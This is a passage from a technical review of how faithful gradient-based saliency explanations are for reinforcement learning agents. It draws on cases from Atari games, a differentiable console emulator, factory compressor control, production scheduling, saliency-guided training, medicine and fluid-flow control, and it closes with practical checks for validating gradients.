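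The result is clearest for the grid version of Pac-Man. The agent has four actions, so random guesses would agree with it 25% of the time, and the plain gradient did barely better. The input is zeros and ones that record whether each square contains a pellet. As with the key in the adventure game, training doesn't constrain the slope for such a feature, whereas occlusion removes the pellet and measures the difference. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that the gradient methods may suffer from using states that cannot occur in the game. With screen images as input, where brightness varies more gradually, the gap was much smaller, and in Space Invaders the plain gradient did better than occlusion.

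The scores also depend on how one combines the features. When Chen and colleagues gave nearby features more weight instead of using a fixed distance limit, the plain gradient's agreement for the actor-critic agent in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 33% to 17%, while SARFA's agreement on the grid rose from 52% to 65%.

An accurate gradient can still get a low agreement score. With the obstacle at a distance of 0.4, the car swerves. The gradients of its Q-values with respect to distance are 4 for going straight and 1 for swerving, while the gradients with respect to fuel are equal for both actions. The reconstruction therefore predicts going straight, which is wrong. The gradients correctly show that more distance would favour going straight, but the agent swerves because the distance is so small. The reconstruction assumes that the presence of a feature attracts the agent towards some action, which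 is more reasonable for food than for a distance.

### A console with known workings

These tests all lack an independent account of what the model does. Neuroscientists have had a similar problem. Maier and colleagues recount that in 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor and failed to discover how it works, even with unlimited data. The chip, the MOS 6502, is almost the same as the one in the Atari 2600. Jonas and Kording could not try gradient methods because their simulation was not differentiable.

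Maier and colleagues therefore wrote two differentiable versions of the whole console. They compared these with the emulator used in the original DQN work by running the same sequence of joystick moves on each. In all 64 supported games, every byte of memory and every pixel matched in every frame.

Some steps are easy to differentiate. Reading a byte from memory is the same as adding up all the bytes after multiplying the chosen one by 1 and the rest by 0, and this sum has a gradient. A yes-or-no decision has no useful slope, so the program pairs the exact result, "hard", with a smooth approximation, "soft", and computes

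$$\text{soft}+\operatorname{sg}(\text{hard}-\text{soft})$$

The symbol sg means that the term in brackets is treated as a constant when differentiating. The expression therefore has exactly the value of "hard" but the derivative of "soft". The game runs exactly as on the original machine, while the derivatives are *surrogate gradients*, which describe a smoothed substitute.

The surrogate depends on the amount of smoothing. It replaces a decision with a curve $\sigma(\alpha z)$ that rises from 0 to 1, where *z* is how far the condition is from the switching point and α sets the steepness. At *z* = 0.25, the curve's slope is 0.47 for α = 2, 0.89 for α = 6 and 0.13 for α = 20, although the game's output is the same in each case. The known standard is therefore the console's program, not any particular gradient.

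Maier and colleagues checked the smoothed derivative against the program of Space Invaders, where the plain derivative for the joystick is zero. For moving the cannon to the right, the smoothed derivative was +35.7 for joystick right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches how the game works.

Maier and colleagues present this as a foundation and leave the ranking of explanation methods to later work. Their console could show what in the game causes a change in the score. But it does not show what a Q-network computes, because fully understanding a game does not explain how a network trained on it works. Testing explanations of an agent this way would also require an agent whose decision rule is known, such as one written by hand.

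### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

SmoothGrad maps did worst in the deletion test on Breakout, although they had changed substantially when Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels. The two tests used different models, but both results could hold for a single network, because the maps can depend on what the network has learned and still show its reaction to random specks that never appear in the game.

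An explanation can also pass a deletion test without using the network. Breakout has a few bright objects on a black background, so an edge detector would mark the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Deleting those pixels would ruin the agent's play, so the edge detector would pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, notes that guided backpropagation and its variants do well on other measures even though they fail the randomisation tests.

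LRP's lead in the deletion test may have a similar cause. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the basic form of LRP equals gradient times input, as Adebayo and colleagues note, so black pixels score zero and no deletions are wasted on them. A plain gradient map can mark black pixels, and deleting those has no effect. Multiplying by the input also keeps the outline of the image visible when the weights are random, which is why it hurts LRP in the randomisation test. Helmboldt suggests instead that plain gradients are less accurate because they can reflect how much the weights needed adjusting, but that describes gradients used in training, not saliency maps.

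Tests can also disagree because they measure different outputs. Suppose a map of the car's Q-value correctly ranks fuel first. Setting the fuel reading to zero lowers both Q-values by 8, so a deletion test that measures the Q-value would give the map a good score. A test that measures how the car drives, as Helmboldt's does for Breakout, would give the same map a bad score because the driving would not change.

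## Reports of use in industrial control and in training

Engineers have used gradients to judge whether a controller is fit for use. They know how the machinery works, so they can tell whether it makes physical sense for particular inputs to have large gradients. This check can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

### A factory's compressors

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* studies a tool factory whose compressed air comes from three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is only on or off. The researchers built a simulation from about two weeks of measurements and trained a PPO agent in it. The agent receives the tank pressure, a forecast of demand for the next 5 to 25 seconds, and the current level of each compressor. Its reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure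 and frequent switching. On data from one representative day, the agent used about 4% less energy than the factory's own controller.

The researchers averaged the absolute gradient of the policy, not of a Q-value, over 800 randomly generated states. They tested four configurations, with one or three compressors and one, three or five forecast steps, and pressure had the largest gradient in all of them. The first forecast value usually had the second largest, and the compressor levels had little effect.

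SHAP gave much the same ranking, except in the version with three compressors and three forecast steps, where it ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value. The gap between pressure and the other inputs was also smaller with SHAP. Units may partly explain this, because the normalised pressure runs only from about −0.3 to 0.3, whereas the forecast runs from 0 to about 1. Multiplying the pressure gradient by 0.6, the width of the pressure's range, would make the comparison fairer.

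As a third method, the researchers fed the policy made-up inputs, holding the pressure fixed and raising the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At lower pressures, the compressors' output rose with the forecast, smoothly with one compressor and in jumps with three. This confirms that the forecast affects the policy. It also shows that the averaged gradient can miss the effect of a jump if most of the sampled states lie on either side of it.

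These sweeps change the policy's input and record its output, but they do not measure the effect on the plant. The researchers could have frozen the forecast in their simulation and measured how much of the energy saving disappeared. That would show whether the saving depends on anticipating demand or only on keeping the pressure lower.

They also computed SHAP values for an agent trained for only five iterations, and one compressor's level ranked first. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only if the agent has learned a plausible strategy. But a badly trained agent may really depend on the wrong input, and then a faithful explanation has to rank that input first. An engineer who dismisses such a ranking as meaningless could miss the fault they are looking for.

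### A production schedule

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) explains an agent that schedules work for a German manufacturer of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which wait in a buffer until one of four assembly stations needs them. The agent chooses which type to make next. Its reward penalises product changeovers and "criticality", which is the next day's unmet demand for a product divided by how long the buffered stock will last.

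Fischer and colleagues applied DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) and input times gradient to the network's output for each product. They interpreted a positive score to mean that the input made the agent more likely to choose that product, so the scores describe preferences between actions rather than expected reward.

The researchers object that many explanation methods produce claims that nobody can refute, make no use of expert knowledge, and relate inputs to outputs without establishing causes. They therefore write down hypotheses before computing any explanation, using knowledge of the factory, the reward function and summary statistics of the agent's decisions. They expected the agent to make whatever product was critical, and otherwise to avoid a changeover by staying with the current product. If the explanations match the hypotheses, production planners can read the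 hypotheses instead of dozens of plots. If they don't, the researchers revise the hypotheses, question the explanation method or look for a fault in the agent.

For product 5, which the agent made most often, the three largest scores from input times gradient were −0.17 for the product's own buffer, +0.12 for product 8's buffer and +0.10 for having just made product 5. All three fit the hypotheses. The scores for products 7 and 8, which the agent made less often, did not support the changeover hypothesis.

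Fischer and colleagues then tried a second week, in which the agent made only products 4 and 5. DeepSHAP again mostly matched the hypotheses, but input times gradient gave contradictory results. The largest score for product 4 was about 4 billionths, although the agent made that product 37 times. If the outputs are probabilities, a saturated softmax could explain such small scores. Fischer and colleagues list detecting saturation as an advantage of input times gradient, but when the gradient is zero, the score is zero whatever the input.

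Multiplying the gradient by the input also works badly for this task. If the output for a product falls by 1 as its buffer goes from empty (0) to full (1), a nearly empty buffer of 0.1 scores −0.1 and a full one scores −1. The score is closest to zero when a shortage is the reason for making the product. A yes-or-no input, like a black pixel, scores zero whenever its value is 0.

The workflow is better than interpreting the scores with no prior expectation, but it is not a strict test. The two hypotheses can predict opposite effects, since a full buffer is a reason to stop making a product while avoiding a changeover is a reason to continue. Almost any result is therefore easy to explain afterwards. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that they lack precise rules for deciding when an explanation deviates from a hypothesis. They also had to rebuild the network to apply the methods, and in five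 cases the rebuilt network's prediction differed from the original's. They did not measure faithfulness, and they say that the methods cannot provide evidence of causal effects.

### Training a Q-network with its own saliency map

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use saliency maps to train agents that keep working when the background changes. They start from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose critic estimates Q(s,a) for continuous actions. Their method, the *saliency-guided Q-network* (SGQN), adds four steps:

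1. Compute a saliency map of Q(s,a) for a stored image. Bertoin and colleagues use guided backpropagation instead of the plain gradient.
2. Turn the map into a mask *M* that is 1 at the highest-scoring pixels and 0 elsewhere. The mask keeps the top 5% of pixels in three of their tasks and the top 2% in the other two.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which blacks out everything else, and penalise any change in the Q-value.
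4. Blend the original image with a random photograph, and train an extra part of the network to predict the original mask from the blended image.

The penalty in the third step is

$$L_C=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s\odot M,\,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where ⊙ multiplies the image and the mask pixel by pixel. Training adds this to the critic's usual error. The fourth step encourages the early layers to keep information about where the important pixels are, whatever the background looks like.

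Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, with a fixed background. They then tested the agents with videos in the background. The hard version of the test also replaced the ground and the shadows. These are the average returns over the five tasks:

| Agent | Training background | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
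| SAC with the penalty on masked images | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN, with both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The best competing method averaged 468 on the hard videos. Mask prediction accounts for most of the gain on the training background, but the agent needs both additions to do well on the hard videos.

Bertoin and colleagues also tested two robot-arm tasks with altered colours and textures. On a reaching task, SGQN averaged 24.9 in the altered scenes, close to its training score of 31.8, while the best competitor averaged −6.1. On a peg-in-box task, SGQN had the best average but scored −72.0 in one of the three altered scenes, where a competitor scored 16.9.

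An independent comparison, *RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023), found that the benefit of SGQN depends on the task. On a simulated robot hand, SGQN was almost the only method that still worked after large changes to the camera's position and angle. But it was ineffective at indoor navigation and got worse at driving, both of which use a first-person view. Yuan and colleagues suggest that SGQN works by separating the controlled body from the background, which doesn't help when the body isn't visible. Keeping only a few per cent of the pixels may also remove too much from a scene full of relevant objects.

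### Do better scores mean that the maps were faithful?

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes between evaluating an explanation by its fidelity, which researchers measure with deletion tests, and evaluating it by whether it improves an agent's performance. An explanation can help improve an agent without passing a deletion test.

SGQN's results provide little evidence about the explanation gradient, because SGQN uses guided backpropagation, which does not compute the derivative of the Q-value. Nor do the scores show that the guided backpropagation maps were accurate at the start. The penalty makes the network's Q-value depend more on the marked pixels, so an inaccurate map can become more accurate as the network adapts to it. Bertoin and colleagues expect the first maps to look random. They argue that training still works because neighbouring pixels are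 so similar that a random selection usually contains enough information to estimate the Q-value.

A mask from an edge detector might also have worked, since it would mark the outline of a moving figure. Training some agents with such masks and others with random ones would show how much of the improvement depends on the Q-network's own map. Comparing the two additions does not isolate this effect, because every version with an addition uses masks from the Q-network.

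A small penalty at the end of training would be better evidence, because it would show that the network can recover nearly the same Q-value from the masked image. But the outline of the mask could reveal the figure's position. Tests that retrain a network on altered images have the same problem.

The trained agent's map leaves the background mostly dark, and the video tests support the map on this point, since replacing the background harms SGQN much less than the other agents. Its average still falls from 938 to 747 on the hard videos, so it does not ignore the background completely. Bertoin and colleagues also checked their maps with occlusion and a variant of Grad-CAM, because training on one kind of map could make that kind look good without making it accurate. The maps from both methods also marked mainly the controlled object, though the researchers compared them only by eye.

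*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea by training the value function on altered images together with their own saliency maps. It also aims to improve performance in new scenes, so higher scores would leave the same question unanswered.

### Recent uses in medicine and fluid control

Some recent medical studies compare an agent's explanations with its results. *New insights into automatic treatment planning for cancer radiotherapy* (2025) applied integrated gradients to an actor-critic agent that adjusts the settings of a treatment plan. The study compared versions of the agent from different stages of training and found that a well-trained agent could identify where the planned radiation dose exceeded the limits. This links sensible attributions to good plans but does not show that the highlighted inputs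 caused the agent's choices.

Studies of sepsis treatment have used other methods. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses SHAP to explain a policy trained by Q-learning. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains random forests to imitate a policy, then shuffles one input at a time and measures how much worse the forests predict the policy's actions. The result explains the random forests, which may rely on different inputs than the policy does.

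A much stricter check comes from fluid dynamics. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, train controllers for tasks such as reducing the drag on a cylinder by rotating it. Simulating the flow accurately is expensive, so they train a cheaper model to predict the result and improve the controller by following that model's gradient with respect to the action. Before relying on this gradient, they compare it with an estimate from the accurate simulation:

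$$g_i=\frac{J(x,\,a+\epsilon e_i)-J(x,\,a-\epsilon e_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

*J* is the quantity to be minimised, summed over a fixed period from state *x*, and $\epsilon e_i$ is a small change to one component of the action. The comparison uses states held out of the model's training. To pass, the two gradients must have a correlation of at least 0.70 and agree in sign at least 70% of the time. With several actuators, the median of the per-actuator correlations must also be at least 0.50.

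In practice, a model can predict values accurately and still have an inaccurate gradient. One model's predictions of *J* had a correlation of 0.9996 with the true values, but its gradient had a correlation of only 0.459 with the simulation's. Another model passed the check around one fixed action but failed around the actions that the finished controller used, so a gradient needs to be checked where the agent operates.

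An accurate gradient did not guarantee good control either. One model's gradient had a correlation of 0.996 with the simulation's, but a controller trained through it made *J* 0.52% worse when Kong and Fresca left out their usual safeguards. These safeguards start the controller from a simple feedback rule and keep it close to that rule. Performance is therefore a poor measure of a gradient's accuracy, whether the controller does well or badly.

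Kong and Fresca's gradient is with respect to the action and comes from a model of the flow, so it is not an explanation gradient. But anyone with a simulator that can start from a chosen state could check a Q-value's state gradient in a similar way. They would run one set of simulations with a feature slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, taking the same first action in both and then following the agent's policy. The difference in average return, divided by the difference in the feature, estimates the true slope.

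### Practical checks

These cases support four checks before anyone relies on a gradient:

1. Put the inputs on comparable scales, and report the range assumed for each.

2. To explain a choice between actions, differentiate the gap between their Q-values. The scheduling study allows a similar calculation with its action scores. If its averages for products 5 and 8 cover the same decisions, subtracting them gives about −0.30 for product 8's buffer and +0.30 for product 5's. Stock of either product therefore favours making the other. The compressor agent chooses from a continuous range, so differentiating its policy is a reasonable alternative.

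3. Compare the gradient's prediction with the effect of a realistic change. The compressor study already has the network's outputs at pressures from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. If the gradient at 7.9 bar does not predict the output at 8.1 bar, an engineer should rely on the measured difference for a change of that size.

4. Change the cause in a simulator and let the agent act. In one of the decisions that Fischer and colleagues describe, the agent switches from product 5 to product 8, whose buffer is low. Restarting the simulation at that point with more of product 8 in the buffer would show whether the shortage caused the switch. Editing only the buffer input would not be enough, because the agent also receives the unmet demand, which falls when the buffer is fuller. The simulator would update both.
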